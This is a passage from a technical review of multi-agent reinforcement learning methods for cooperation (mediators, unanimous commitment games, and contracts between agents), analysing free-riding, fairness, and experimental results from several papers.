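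Ivanov and colleagues deny that subtracting the outsiders' rewards trains the mediator to punish them. They say the members merely cooperate less often when an agent stays out. That is accurate for the public goods game, where the worst the members can do to an outsider is contribute nothing, which leaves it with the 0 it would get without a mediator. But in a game where agents can harm each other, the same term would reward the mediator for harming outsiders.

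This also limits the fairness claim. Ivanov and colleagues call the mediator fair because each member expects at least as much as it would get by acting alone. But an agent that acts alone still faces a mediator that controls all the other members. If the mediator can threaten refusers with enough harm, agents may prefer to commit even though they would all be better off without a mediator.

### When the naive mediator is enough

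In the prisoner's dilemma the constraints are unnecessary, because when only one agent commits, defecting on its behalf is best for that agent and also deters the other from refusing to commit. Ivanov and colleagues trained two agents with a naive mediator. Averaged over 50 runs, the agents committed with probabilities of 0.96 and 0.967. When both committed, the mediator cooperated for each with probability 0.979, and when only one committed, it cooperated for that agent about 1% of the time. Without the mediator, the same kind of agents almost always defected.

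This shows that learners can get past the tie between Commit and Defect when the other agent always defects. It is an easy case, though, because there are only two agents, and free-riding on a coalition requires at least three.

### Free-riding among three agents

In the public goods game with three agents and a multiplier of 2, the naive mediator contributes for a coalition of two or three, but not for a lone member, who would lose by contributing. As the previous section showed, when two agents join, they earn 1/3 each and the outsider earns 4/3, more than the 1 it would earn by joining. If either member left, the mediator would stop contributing for the other and both would earn 0, so they stay. The coalition therefore settles at two, and the third agent free-rides.

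The constrained mediator can prevent this by contributing less often when one agent stays out. Let $p$ be the probability that it contributes for each member of a coalition of two. The outsider then expects $4p/3$. At $p = 0.75$, this equals the 1 it would get by joining, so it is indifferent. The two members then expect 0.25 each, instead of the 1/3 they would get at $p = 1$.

Ivanov and colleagues work this out only for three agents, but the same arithmetic applies to a group of any size. If $N-1$ agents have committed and the mediator contributes for each with probability $p$, the lone outsider expects $n(N-1)p/N$, where $n$ is the multiplier. If it joins, it gets $n-1$. Setting the two equal gives

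$$p=\frac{N(n-1)}{n(N-1)}.$$

With a multiplier of 2, $p$ is 0.75 for three agents and about 0.56 for ten. For 25 agents and a multiplier of 5, it is about 0.83. Since the multiplier is smaller than the number of agents, $p$ is always below 1, so the mediator always has to withhold some cooperation when one agent is missing. As the group grows, $p$ falls towards $1-1/n$. The formula covers only the case where one agent is missing, and the mediator also needs a policy for every smaller coalition.

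### Why not withhold everything?

Like the all-or-nothing mediator of the previous section, a mediator that set $p$ to 0 would also deter free-riding, but the two members would each earn 0 instead of 0.25. This loss never occurs if everyone always commits, but it matters here because the method trains the mediator to do well for every coalition, including those that form when an agent refuses by accident or while experimenting.

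The choice of $p$ also affects how easily the agents learn to commit. Suppose each of the other two agents commits with probability $q$ and otherwise keeps its unit. With $p$ at 0, an agent's average gain from committing is $q^2$, as in the previous section. With $p$ at 0.75, the average gain is $q(1-q)/2$, because the agent gains only when exactly one of the others commits.

| Probability that each other agent commits | Gain from committing if $p=0$ | Gain from committing if $p=0.75$ |
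|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.045 |
| 1/3 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.045 |

When commitment is rare, a mediator that contributes for partial coalitions gives agents more reason to commit. This fits Ivanov and colleagues' argument that agents will more easily discover the benefits of committing together if they also gain from committing in smaller groups. The harsher mediator gives agents much more reason to stay committed once commitment is common. At $p=0.75$, the incentive falls to zero as the others approach full commitment, so some refusals are likely to persist.

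Gradient training usually pushes a policy towards one action or the other, but the multipliers let it settle on a probability like 0.75. Leaving the IC term aside, the mediator's reward for a coalition of two is the members' total, $2p/3$, minus $\lambda^e$ times the outsider's $4p/3$. This reward rises with $p$ when $\lambda^e$ is below 1/2 and falls when it is above, so training pushes the mediator towards always contributing in the first case and never contributing in the second. The multiplier $\lambda^e$ goes up whenever the outsider gains by refusing and down whenever it would gain by joining. Both $p$ and $\lambda^e$ can stop changing only where the outsider is indifferent between joining and refusing.

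### What the agents learned

Ivanov and colleagues trained groups of three, ten and 25 agents, with multipliers of 2, 2 and 5. The figures are averages over ten runs. Agents get a reward of 0 if nobody contributes and 1 if everybody does.

| | 3 agents | 10 agents | 25 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward, no mediator** | 0.012 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Reward, naive mediator** | 0.652 | 0.005 | 0.014 |
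| **Reward, constrained mediator** | 0.891 | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| **Commitment rate, naive mediator** | 0.658 | 0.159 | 0.121 |
| **Commitment rate, constrained mediator** | 0.916 | 0.961 | 0.933 |

With three agents, the naive mediator produced almost exactly the predicted outcome, in which two agents commit and one free-rides, so the average reward and the commitment rate are both 2/3. If each agent had instead committed at random two-thirds of the time, the average reward would have been only about 0.59.

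The constrained mediator learned to contribute with probability 0.774 when one of the three agents refused to commit and 0.996 when all three committed. If the other two agents always commit, 0.774 is slightly too high to deter refusal, since an agent that refuses would expect a payoff of 1.03. But the others commit only 91.6% of the time. If they otherwise keep their units, the probability at which an agent is indifferent between committing and refusing rises from 0.75 to about 0.79, because an agent that commits also earns something when only one of the others commits. The learned policy therefore matches the theory better than a comparison with 0.75 suggests.

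In the larger groups, the naive mediator did much worse than free-riding alone would explain. With ten agents and a multiplier of 2, a coalition gains by contributing if it has six or more members. If six agents committed and four free-rode, nobody would gain by switching, and the average reward would be 0.6. The agents ended at 0.005, probably because they rarely came across a large enough coalition. If each agent starts by picking among the three actions at random, six or more commit only about 8% of the time.

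With 25 agents and a multiplier of 5, six members are again enough, and random play usually produces that many. But each member gains 0.8 by leaving if the coalition stays large enough without it, and if many leave at once, the coalition collapses. The constraints therefore seem to have done more than bring in the last few free-riders. Without them, almost all cooperation disappeared in both large groups.

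The commitment rate is an imperfect measure of cooperation because an agent that commits agrees to let the mediator act for it, and the mediator may still defect. In the ten-agent results, the agents committed 96% of the time, but the mediator contributed for its members only 86% of the time.

For larger groups, Ivanov and colleagues used the game's symmetry to simplify the mediator's training. Twenty-five agents can form more than 33 million coalitions, but the mediator's critic received only the number of members, and its actor applied the same policy to all of them. This left 25 cases to learn. The shortcut wouldn't be available in a game where the agents have different roles.

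### When one agent has to lose out

Free-riding is not the only reason to refuse a mediator. An agent may also refuse because the mediator would sacrifice its interests for the sake of the total. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which the second agent, who chooses the column, has an additional action called Sacrifice:

| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects | Second agent sacrifices |
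|---|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **First agent defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Mutual cooperation gives a total of 4, while Sacrifice gives a total of 5, all of which goes to the first agent. If both agents commit, the naive mediator therefore chooses Sacrifice. The second agent would then get 0, but it can get 1 by refusing to commit and defecting. In the experiment it committed 0.2% of the time, and both agents defected, much as they did without a mediator. The first agent committed 61% of the time, but this made no difference because the mediator would defect for it anyway.

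A constrained mediator can mix the two outcomes. If it chooses mutual cooperation with probability $x$ and Sacrifice otherwise, the second agent's expected payoff is $2x$, so it is willing to commit as long as $x$ is at least 1/2. The expected total payoff, $4x+5(1-x)$, falls as $x$ rises, so the best voluntary arrangement is an equal mix with a total of 4.5.

The trained mediator came close, choosing mutual cooperation with probability 0.601 and Sacrifice with probability 0.398. The agents committed with probabilities of 0.995 and 0.982, and social welfare was about 4.35. For this game, the mediator chose the two agents' actions jointly, and Ivanov and colleagues kept $\log\lambda$ between −4 and 4 so that the constraint would neither lose its effect nor outweigh the main objective.

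The fairness claim is limited in this game, because the mediator has to give each agent enough to make it join but its objective doesn't require it to share the rest. At the theoretical optimum, the first agent's payoff rises from 1 under mutual defection to 3.5, while the second agent's stays at 1. In the experiment, the learned mix gave the second agent slightly more, an expected payoff of about 1.2 when both agents commit.

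A planner who could force both agents to obey would reach a total of 5. Leaving the agents free to refuse lowers that total by half a point. Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that this freedom doesn't reduce welfare in symmetric games, but the agents here have different roles.

### The commitment window

The commitments described so far last one time step, but Ivanov and colleagues also allow longer ones. With a commitment window of $k$, agents can commit only every $k$ steps, and the mediator acts for those that do until the window ends. Agents that refuse must act for themselves until the next opportunity to commit.

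An agent shouldn't learn from individual actions that the mediator chose for it, so training skips those steps. Instead, the agent evaluates its decision to commit by everything that happens during the window:

$$\delta=\sum_{l=t}^{t+k-1}\gamma^{\,l-t}r_{i,l}+\gamma^k V_i(o_{i,t+k})-V_i(o_{i,t}).$$

This is the earlier actor-critic comparison, extended to $k$ steps. The IC and E constraints need to hold only on average over those steps, so the mediator can leave an agent worse off in one step if a gain in another makes up for it.

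A two-step game shows the effect. Its payoffs are those of the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, except that mutual cooperation in the first step gives −1 to the first agent and 4 to the second. Mutual cooperation still gives a higher total in both steps, so the naive mediator cooperates in both whenever it can.

With $k=1$, the first agent committed with probability 0.013 in the first step and 0.997 in the second. The second agent committed in both steps most of the time. With $k=2$, the agents had to commit to both steps or neither, and they committed with probabilities of 0.991 and 0.9995. The first agent committed despite a loss of 1 because its expected gain afterwards was 2.

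Ivanov and colleagues conclude that a longer window gives the mediator more power to raise social welfare. In this game, it raises total welfare from about 4 to about 7 but lowers the first agent's return from about 2 to about 1. That agent would prefer to refuse in the first step and commit in the second, and the longer window takes away that option. Committing is still voluntary, in that the agent can refuse and get 0. But the designer chooses $k$, and by choosing a longer window can move the agents from an outcome that one of them prefers to one with higher total welfare.

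### Ten turns of the public goods game

The longest game in the experiments has ten turns. Each agent starts with one unit and decides every turn whether to contribute half of what it has. Its earnings carry over to the next turn, so returns compound. With a multiplier of 2, if all three agents contribute every turn, their holdings grow by a factor of 1.5 each turn, and each agent ends with about 58 units.

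Ivanov and colleagues trained agents with windows of one turn and ten turns, again averaging over ten runs. These are the rewards on a scale from 0 to 1:

| | 3 agents, $k=1$ | 3 agents, $k=10$ | 10 agents, $k=1$ | 10 agents, $k=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No mediator** | 0.019 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| **Naive mediator** | 0.145 | 0.963 | 0.000 | 0.788 |
| **Constrained mediator** | 0.478 | 0.986 | 0.729 | 0.787 |

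With a ten-turn window, the constraints made almost no difference. The naive mediator did as well as the constrained one in the ten-agent game and nearly as well in the three-agent game. This is because gains compound over the ten turns. If two of three agents contribute in every turn while the third always keeps everything, the free-rider ends with about 16 units and the other two with about 5 each. The free-rider would have 58 units if it contributed too. An agent that must either commit or refuse for the whole game is therefore clearly better off committing, and the naive mediator doesn't need to withhold anything.

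With a one-turn window, the agents can commit in some turns and refuse in others. If all three agents have the same amount in the last turn and two of them contribute, the third multiplies its holdings by 1.67 if it keeps everything and by 1.5 if it contributes. The naive mediator again ended up with two members and one free-rider. The constrained mediator raised the reward from 0.145 to 0.478 and the commitment rate from 0.667 to 0.8, but the reward was still less than half of what the agents could have earned. To explain the shortfall, Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the multipliers may need to vary with the situation, or that one-turn commitments may be too short for the mediator to do better.

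This result also casts doubt on the claim that any emergent behaviour is an equilibrium by design, because freedom to deviate guarantees an equilibrium only if the agents discover the deviations that would benefit them. Under the naive mediator, the reward of 0.145 is close to what the group would earn if one agent refused to commit in every turn. That agent would end with about 16 units. If it instead committed in the first turn and free-rode in the remaining nine, while the others kept committing, it would end with about 19.5, because its contribution would make the others richer and they would contribute more later. So if the figures do reflect one permanent free-rider, that agent had not found its best response.

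The ten-agent game has a multiplier of 5, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of group size. Even with the longest window, the ten agents committed to the naive mediator only 85% of the time and to the constrained one only 91%. Ivanov and colleagues attribute this to the game's greater complexity.

### An earlier mediator that avoids punishment

*Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) had already tested mediators with learning agents. Each agent submits an action and says whether the mediator may replace it. The mediator then chooses the actions that give the consenting agents the highest total payoff, provided none of them gets less than if everyone had played their submitted actions. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents can both submit Defect and give permission, and the mediator has both cooperate instead. With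 two agents, giving permission is never worse for an agent than playing the same action without it.

McAleer and colleagues designed the Pareto mediator as an alternative to a mediator that makes every agent who commits punish anyone who refuses. They argued that agents who are still learning will rarely all commit at the same moment, so those who do commit spend most of their time punishing others at a loss to themselves. They compared the two mediators in Cleanup, a simulated world in which two agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans a polluted river. The agents learned to let the Pareto mediator act for them in every episode and never learned to use the punishing one. In a simulation of restaurant bookings, they also varied how much information the mediator had about the agents' tastes. When it had little, the Pareto mediator did better than a central planner with the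 same information, because agents could refuse bookings they didn't want.

The Pareto mediator does not solve free-riding, however, and its guarantee fails with more than two agents. Suppose that all three agents in the public goods game submit "keep" and two of them give permission. The mediator contributes for those two, which raises their payoffs from 0 to 1/3 but gives the third agent 4/3. The naive mediator of Ivanov and colleagues does the same. The punishing mediator would contribute for nobody, which deters the third agent but leaves the other two with 0. Contributing with probability 0.75 is a compromise that withholds just enough to remove the reward for refusing. The Pareto mediator also needs to be given the agents' payoffs for each outcome or, as in Cleanup, a cooperative policy trained in advance, whereas the mediator of Ivanov and colleagues learns its policy while the agents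 learn theirs.

### Limits of the experiments

The experiments are very small. Most of the games last one round, none lasts more than ten, and every network has two layers of at most 32 units. Ivanov and colleagues chose games in which the cooperative policy is obvious, so that the only difficulty is getting self-interested agents to accept it. In a more realistic environment, the mediator would have to learn how to cooperate while keeping the agents willing to commit, and errors in its critic would affect both tasks. The constraints rely heavily on the critic's estimates of what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently, and those estimates are harder to learn for coalitions that rarely form.

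They also didn't compare their mediator with other methods. They argue that methods for maximising social welfare would find the best policy in these games trivially, so matching or beating them would mean little. Among methods that look for cooperative equilibria, they considered only LOLA and its variants, an early family of opponent-shaping methods, and ruled them out because they worked only for two players and needed to know how the game moves from state to state. These are reasonable grounds for leaving out those methods. But the experiments compare the constrained mediator only with a naive one and with none, so we can't tell from them whether it is better than a simple all-or-nothing rule, a system of payments or the Pareto mediator.

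The constraints protect only against one agent refusing at a time. Ivanov and colleagues leave group refusals to future work because the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of agents. They also assume that everyone trusts a central mediator to act as promised, and mention cryptography as a possible replacement. The later paper *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limits the mediator to selecting which agent leads. Zhu and colleagues let agents commit voluntarily to future plans that they propose themselves.

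## Commitments and contracts among the agents themselves

Somebody has to build a mediator, train it to maximise total welfare and make sure that it acts as promised. Zhu and colleagues avoid the need for this third party in their Markov Commitment Game by having the agents write their own agreements. The agreements must still be enforced, and in the experiments the environment does this by carrying out any plan that every agent has accepted.

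### Propose, commit, act

Every time step has three stages:

1. Each agent observes the state and announces one action that it is willing to take.
2. Each agent sees everyone's proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If all the agents commit, each takes the action it proposed. If any agent refuses, the plan lapses and all of them choose their actions freely.

An agent proposes an action only for itself and only for the current state. It never has to reveal how it would behave in other states or how it decides what to accept. The condition "I will if everyone else will" is part of the third stage, so an agent only has to judge whether the proposed plan is better than no plan. By contrast, the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues respond to one another, so players have to disclose them in full.

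### What unanimity achieves and what it costs

In the public goods game with three agents and a multiplier of 2, each agent earns 1 if all three propose to contribute and then commit. If one refuses to commit, there is no agreement, each agent does best to keep its unit, and all three earn 0. With a naive mediator, the refuser would earn 4/3 by free-riding on a coalition of the other two. The unanimity rule allows no such smaller coalition, so an agent can't refuse and still benefit from the others' commitment. Each agent is pivotal, meaning that if the others have committed, its decision determines whether the agreement takes effect.

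The threat behind the agreement is also credible. Keeping the unit is each agent's dominant action once the plan has lapsed, so no agent has to take a loss to punish the refuser.

Under unanimity, the two willing agents get nothing, whereas with the constrained mediator they would still have earned about 0.25 each. In a group of ten, one agent that always refuses leaves the other nine without an agreement.

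Occasional mistakes also matter more in larger groups. If each of $N$ agents commits independently with probability $q$, they all commit with probability $q^N$. The ten agents in Ivanov and colleagues' one-round experiment committed 96% of the time, and at that rate a unanimous agreement would take effect only about two-thirds of the time. As with the all-or-nothing mediator, untrained agents in large groups get little encouragement to start committing.

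### Cooperation is an equilibrium, and so is defection

Zhu and colleagues analyse a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Suppose each agent proposes to cooperate, commits if the other has also proposed to cooperate, refuses if the other has proposed to defect, and defects whenever there is no agreement. Both then cooperate, and each gets a payoff of −1.

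To show that this is an equilibrium, Zhu and colleagues check each way in which one agent could deviate:

- If it proposes to defect, the other agent refuses and then defects. The deviator gets −2 if it defects too and −3 if it cooperates.
- If it proposes to cooperate but then refuses to commit, the other agent again defects, and the deviator again gets −2 or −3.
- If it changes only what it would do without an agreement, nothing happens, because there is an agreement.

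None of these is better than −1. The result is also Pareto-optimal, meaning no other outcome would make one agent better off without making the other worse off.

Mutual defection remains a second equilibrium. If both agents propose to defect, neither gains by switching alone to proposing cooperation. The partner would accept a plan in which only the switching agent cooperates, but the switching agent would get −3 under that plan and does better to refuse it and get −2. Both agents must change their proposals together to reach a better agreement.

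Proposing cooperation is nevertheless safe for an agent that knows when to refuse, but untrained agents have yet to learn when to do so. If a partner commits half the time regardless of the plan, an agent's proposal doesn't affect whether a plan goes through, and the agent earns 1 more from a completed plan if it proposed to defect. Learners may therefore settle on proposing defection before their partners have learned to refuse it.

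### Differentiable commitment learning

Zhu and colleagues train their agents with a method called differentiable commitment learning. Each agent has three policies: one for making proposals, one for deciding whether to commit, and one for choosing actions when there is no agreement. It also learns an estimate $Q^i(s,a)$ of its own return after the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. If $m$ is the joint proposal and $a$ is what the agents would do without an agreement, agent $i$'s expected return is

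$$V^i(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,A\,Q^i(s,m)+(1-A)\,Q^i(s,a)\,\big],$$

where $A$ is 1 if every agent commits and 0 otherwise.

All three policies follow the gradient of this quantity. The action policy learns only from steps without an agreement. The commitment policy learns partly from a comparison between $Q^i(s,m)$ and $Q^i(s,a)$. This comparison counts only when all the other agents have committed, because otherwise the agent's own decision changes nothing.

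An agent's proposal affects its return partly by making the others more or less likely to commit. An independent learner would learn this only by trial and error. In differentiable commitment learning, the proposal policy is unusual because its gradient passes through the other agents' commitment policies, so the agent can calculate how a small change in its proposal would change their decisions. Commitment is a yes-or-no choice, which has no gradient, so the method uses a smooth approximation during training.

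This requires knowing the other agents' policies. Zhu and colleagues also built a decentralised version in which each agent estimates the others' policies and values. But each agent still needs to observe the others' rewards, because it fits its estimate of another agent's values to the returns the other agent received. The independent learners in the earlier experiments needed to observe only their own rewards.

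### A penalty for other agents' losses

To help agents find good proposals, Zhu and colleagues add an incentive-compatible term to the objective of the proposal policy:

$$\lambda\sum_{j}\min\big\{0,\;\mathbb{E}_{m}[Q^j(s,m)]-\mathbb{E}_{a}[Q^j(s,a)]\big\}.$$

The term in braces is 0 if agent $j$ expects to do at least as well under the proposals as without an agreement. Otherwise, it is the negative of $j$'s expected loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much these losses count.

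The sum runs over all the agents, so training penalises agent $i$ for proposals that would leave another agent worse off. This departs from strict self-interest. Zhu and colleagues reply that the constraints don't sacrifice anyone's self-interest, because each agent can still reject a plan that does not benefit it. That is a good answer to the worry that the penalty might trap agents in bad agreements, but it doesn't make the proposals themselves self-interested, since the designer has put other agents' losses into the training objective.

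The two-player results do not depend on this term. Zhu and colleagues ran their method with and without it, and report on their conference poster that both versions outperformed all the rival methods in all three games, with the term mainly speeding up convergence. The experiments with larger groups used only the version with the term, so they can't show whether agents trained purely on their own rewards would also reach agreement in larger groups.

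### What pairs of agents learned

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents converged to mutual cooperation. The probabilities of proposing cooperation and committing to it approached 1, while the probability of cooperating without an agreement fell to 0. The agents also learned to accept plans in which only the other agent cooperated and to refuse plans in which only they did, so a partner that always proposes defection would not be able to exploit them. The decentralised version reached the same result after larger swings early in training.

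The second test was a 16-step game on a line of four cells. The agents start at opposite ends and move one cell at a time. For each cell an agent has advanced towards the other's starting point, it earns 1 per step and the other loses 2. If both stay at their starting points, both earn 0, and if both advance as far as possible, each loses 3 per step. Agents with differentiable commitment learning gradually learned to stay at their starting points, and none of the other methods reached this outcome.

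The third game is harder, because no single joint action makes both agents better off than they would be without an agreement:

| | A1 | A2 |
|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| **A2** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A2 is dominant, so both agents choose it and get 0. One agent could give way and let the other earn 2, but the agent giving way would lose 1, so it has no reason to agree. If the agents can commit to several steps at once, they can take turns, and each earns 1 over every two steps. Zhu and colleagues extended their method to allow such plans, and the agents learned to alternate. The researchers call the result a tit-for-tat agreement, though the agents follow a binding schedule and do not respond to each other's past moves.

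A fair lottery over who gives way is an alternative to longer plans. It would earn each agent 0.5 per step on average, the same as taking turns, and both would accept it in a single step. The shared lottery in Kalai and colleagues' commitment devices could do this. In the Markov Commitment Game, each proposal is a single definite action, and Zhu and colleagues leave random proposals to future work.

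### Free-riding inside an agreement

Zhu and colleagues also tested groups of up to ten agents in a public goods game with a multiplier of 1.5. The agents accepted each other's plans more than 99% of the time in every group. That alone does not mean everyone contributed, because an agent can propose to keep its unit and the others can accept.

If the agents share the multiplied pot equally, each contributor adds 0.5 to social welfare. When $k$ of $N$ agents contribute, each contributor earns $1.5k/N-1$, so contributors gain from the agreement only if this is above 0. The last two columns below follow from this arithmetic, and the others are the reported results.

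| Agents | Agreement rate | Social welfare | Welfare if all contribute | Fewest contributors who would all gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.994 | 1.491 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 1.989 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.991 | 3.659 | 5.0 | 7 |

With two or three agents, everyone contributed. With five, welfare was almost exactly what four contributors would produce. With ten, it was between what seven and eight would produce. So in both larger groups, the number of free-riders seems to have been roughly the most that the contributors would tolerate.

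An agent can gain by free-riding because the others do better to accept an unequal plan than to refuse it. Suppose five agents have all proposed to contribute, which would earn each of them 0.5. If one changes its proposal to keeping its unit, the other four would still earn 0.2 each by accepting the new plan, compared with 0 by refusing it, and the free-rider would earn 1.2. The four could deter it by refusing every unequal plan, but each would give up 0.2 by carrying out that threat. The incentive-compatible term does not prevent free-riding either, because nobody ends up worse off than without an agreement.

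Unanimity therefore stops agents from free-riding by staying out of an agreement, but they can still free-ride by proposing to do nothing and having the others accept. The constrained mediator doesn't have this problem, because it chooses the members' actions and has no reason to exempt any of them from contributing. Training time also rose from 4 hours for two agents to 32 hours for ten, since the number of possible joint proposals grows exponentially with group size.

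### A retest of the mediator

Zhu and colleagues compared their method, differentiable commitment learning, with the mediator, using code released by Ivanov and colleagues. In the prisoner's dilemma, the unconstrained (naive) mediator came second to differentiable commitment learning. The constrained mediator did worse and converged to neither mutual cooperation nor mutual defection.

They offer several possible explanations. Inaccurate value estimates may have distorted the constrained mediator's policy. The Lagrange multipliers also change throughout training, which changes the mediator's objective. Each agent also learns independently and treats the others as part of its environment, so its environment seems to change as they learn. This last problem applies equally to the unconstrained mediator, which did better, so it can't explain the difference between the two. The other explanations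 are plausible, but no experiment shows which is right.

The result calls for some caution because Zhu and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival. They used nearly the same settings for every method, and those may not have been the best for each. The choice of games also matters, because the ordinary prisoner's dilemma doesn't need the constraints and all three games have only two agents, too few for anyone to free-ride on a coalition. In the conflicting game, they describe multi-step commitments for their own agents but don't report a longer commitment window for the mediator, although its design allows one.

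The retest shows that the constraints can do harm where unnecessary, so a designer who doesn't know in advance whether a game needs them can't safely add them as a precaution. The retest doesn't overturn the finding that they restored most of the lost cooperation in groups of 10 and 25.

### Paying each other to cooperate

An agent won't accept an agreement that covers only actions if it would end up worse off, even if the others would gain far more than it loses. This is true no matter who writes the agreement. In Ivanov and colleagues' game with the Sacrifice action, it kept the best voluntary total at 4.5 instead of 5. If the first agent could promise to give the second slightly more than 1 in reward for choosing Sacrifice, both would gain and the total would be 5.

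In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one learning agent propose a contract before the game starts. The contract specifies payments between the agents, which depend on the state and on everyone's actions and always sum to zero. If every agent accepts, the contract stays in force for the rest of the game. If any agent refuses, they play the original game. The contract changes only what each action earns and leaves agents free to take any action, so no agent can break it.

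Their example uses the same prisoner's dilemma as Zhu and colleagues. Under the contract, each agent that defects pays the other 1.5, and if both defect, the payments cancel:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does. Any payment above 1, which is what an agent loses by cooperating, would also make cooperation the better choice. Both agents expect −1 with the contract and −2 without it, so both accept it, and since neither defects, neither pays.

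It matters that the contract binds both sides. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, study a leader who commits to her own actions and to payments that only she makes. In this prisoner's dilemma, her best plan is to defect and pay the other player 1 to cooperate. She gets −1 and the other player gets −2, for a total of −3, compared with −2 under mutual cooperation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld also show that the best plan is easy to compute with two players. With three or more, the problem is NP-complete when only the leader commits, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

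A payment also has to be binding before the others act. Earlier researchers let agents give each other rewards during play, but once an agent has received help, giving a gift only lowers its own reward. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that such gifts can't change a game's Nash equilibria.

### Why the theory predicts full cooperation

The main theorem in *Get It in Writing* concerns subgame-perfect equilibria, in which each agent's strategy has to be its best choice from every state that could arise, not only from the start. This requirement excludes empty threats. In Cleanup, the game with the apples and the polluted river, an agent might threaten never to clean, however well a contract paid. That threat is empty because the agent would earn more by cleaning once a well-paying contract was in force.

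The theorem covers any Markov game that the agents fully observe. If the agents can choose from a rich enough set of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises social welfare. The argument is short:

- Each of the other agents will veto a contract that leaves it with less than it would get without one. The proposer can therefore get at most the highest possible total, minus what the others would get without a contract.
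- The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that fines any departure from the welfare-maximising policy so heavily that nobody departs from it. The contract also includes a payment on signing that takes away the other agents' gains.
- A contract that led to a lower total would leave less to take, so the proposer does best with one that maximises welfare.

If the others are exactly indifferent and might refuse, the proposer can offer each of them a tiny amount more.

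This seems to remove the bad equilibrium that remains in the Markov Commitment Game, where two agents who propose defection are stuck until both change their proposals. Here, a single agent writes the terms for everybody. But in groups of three or more, if two agents refuse every contract, neither can bring one into force by accepting alone, so neither gains by changing. The conclusion therefore depends on agents voting as if their own vote were decisive.

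The proposer takes all the gain from the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can demand a signing payment of 1, which leaves it with 0 and the other agent with −2. The other agent would get the same −2 without a contract. Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unfair. Letting several agents propose doesn't solve the problem, because an agent may then play badly at first to improve its bargaining position for a later contract, and welfare can fall below its maximum. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who want fairness limit the size of the payments, possibly at some loss of welfare.

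### What agents learned to sign

Christoffersen and colleagues trained groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. In the simplest approach, each agent uses a standard policy-gradient method to learn from its own reward in the game with contracts added. Every group reached the highest possible welfare in the prisoner's dilemma, but groups of four and eight did poorly in Cleanup. Agents must learn how to act under a contract before they can tell whether it is worth signing, so their estimates of its value are poor early in training.

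Their improved method, MOCA, separates these tasks. In the first phase, it imposes random contracts so that the agents learn how to act under each one and what it is worth to them. In the second phase, it freezes this behaviour and trains the agents to propose, accept and refuse contracts. To make agreement more common during this phase, it consults only two randomly chosen agents about each proposal. If each agent independently accepted half of all proposals, seven agents would all accept one in 128, while two would both accept one in four.

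MOCA clearly outperformed both separate training and gifts in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the three more complex games, it did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise total welfare, except in a two-agent game about harvesting apples without exhausting them. There, the agents had so much space that they barely faced a dilemma, and separate training did best. In another game, an ambulance is stuck behind slower cars and is penalised 100 times as much as a car for waiting. It learned to pay the cars to let it through, whereas a mediator that only chose actions could not have compensated them.

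In all these games, the researchers chose in advance what the contracts would cover. In Cleanup, a contract was a single number between 0 and 0.2, the payment for each piece of waste removed. In the harvesting game, it was a fine for eating an apple where few others were growing. The agents had to learn the right amount and whether to accept it, but they didn't have to discover that the contract should target cleaning or restraint. Christoffersen and colleagues describe the contracts as hand-engineered and say this is the main obstacle to using the method in more realistic settings.

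### A retest of contracts

Zhu and colleagues tested MOCA in the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the example where a payment of 1.5 solves the dilemma. It converged to mutual defection after a few iterations. Their explanation is that without a specially chosen set of contracts and hand-written rules, the agents failed to find a contract that both would accept.

This is consistent with the earlier success, because those researchers had restricted contracts to payments for defecting. Together, the two results suggest that much of MOCA's success came from that restriction. The retest also used much smaller networks and batches. Christoffersen and colleagues settled on layers of 64 units and found that updating on only 128 steps at a time hurt performance greatly, except in the first phase of MOCA. Zhu and colleagues used layers of 8 units and batches of 128. Poor settings may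 therefore explain some of the failure, but we can't tell from the retest how much.

### Recommendations that agents may ignore

Both approaches assume that agents know enough about each other's rewards to judge a plan or design a payment. *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games* (Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2025) deals with agents that have private information, such as where a driver wants to go. It reintroduces a central party, the recommender mechanism, which has less power than a mediator and cannot make payments. Each agent reports its private information, and the mechanism recommends a complete policy to each agent, then plays no further part. Agents can lie, ignore the advice or decline to take part.

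Guresti and colleagues train the mechanism to maximise social welfare, with one penalty for what an agent could gain by lying, disobeying or both, and another for what it could gain by opting out. If an agent opts out, the mechanism gives the others a different set of policies, trained to harm the absent agent as much as possible. The others may have no interest in carrying out this punishment. Guresti and colleagues accept this limitation, arguing that agents would run the policies as code, which is hard to change mid-game.

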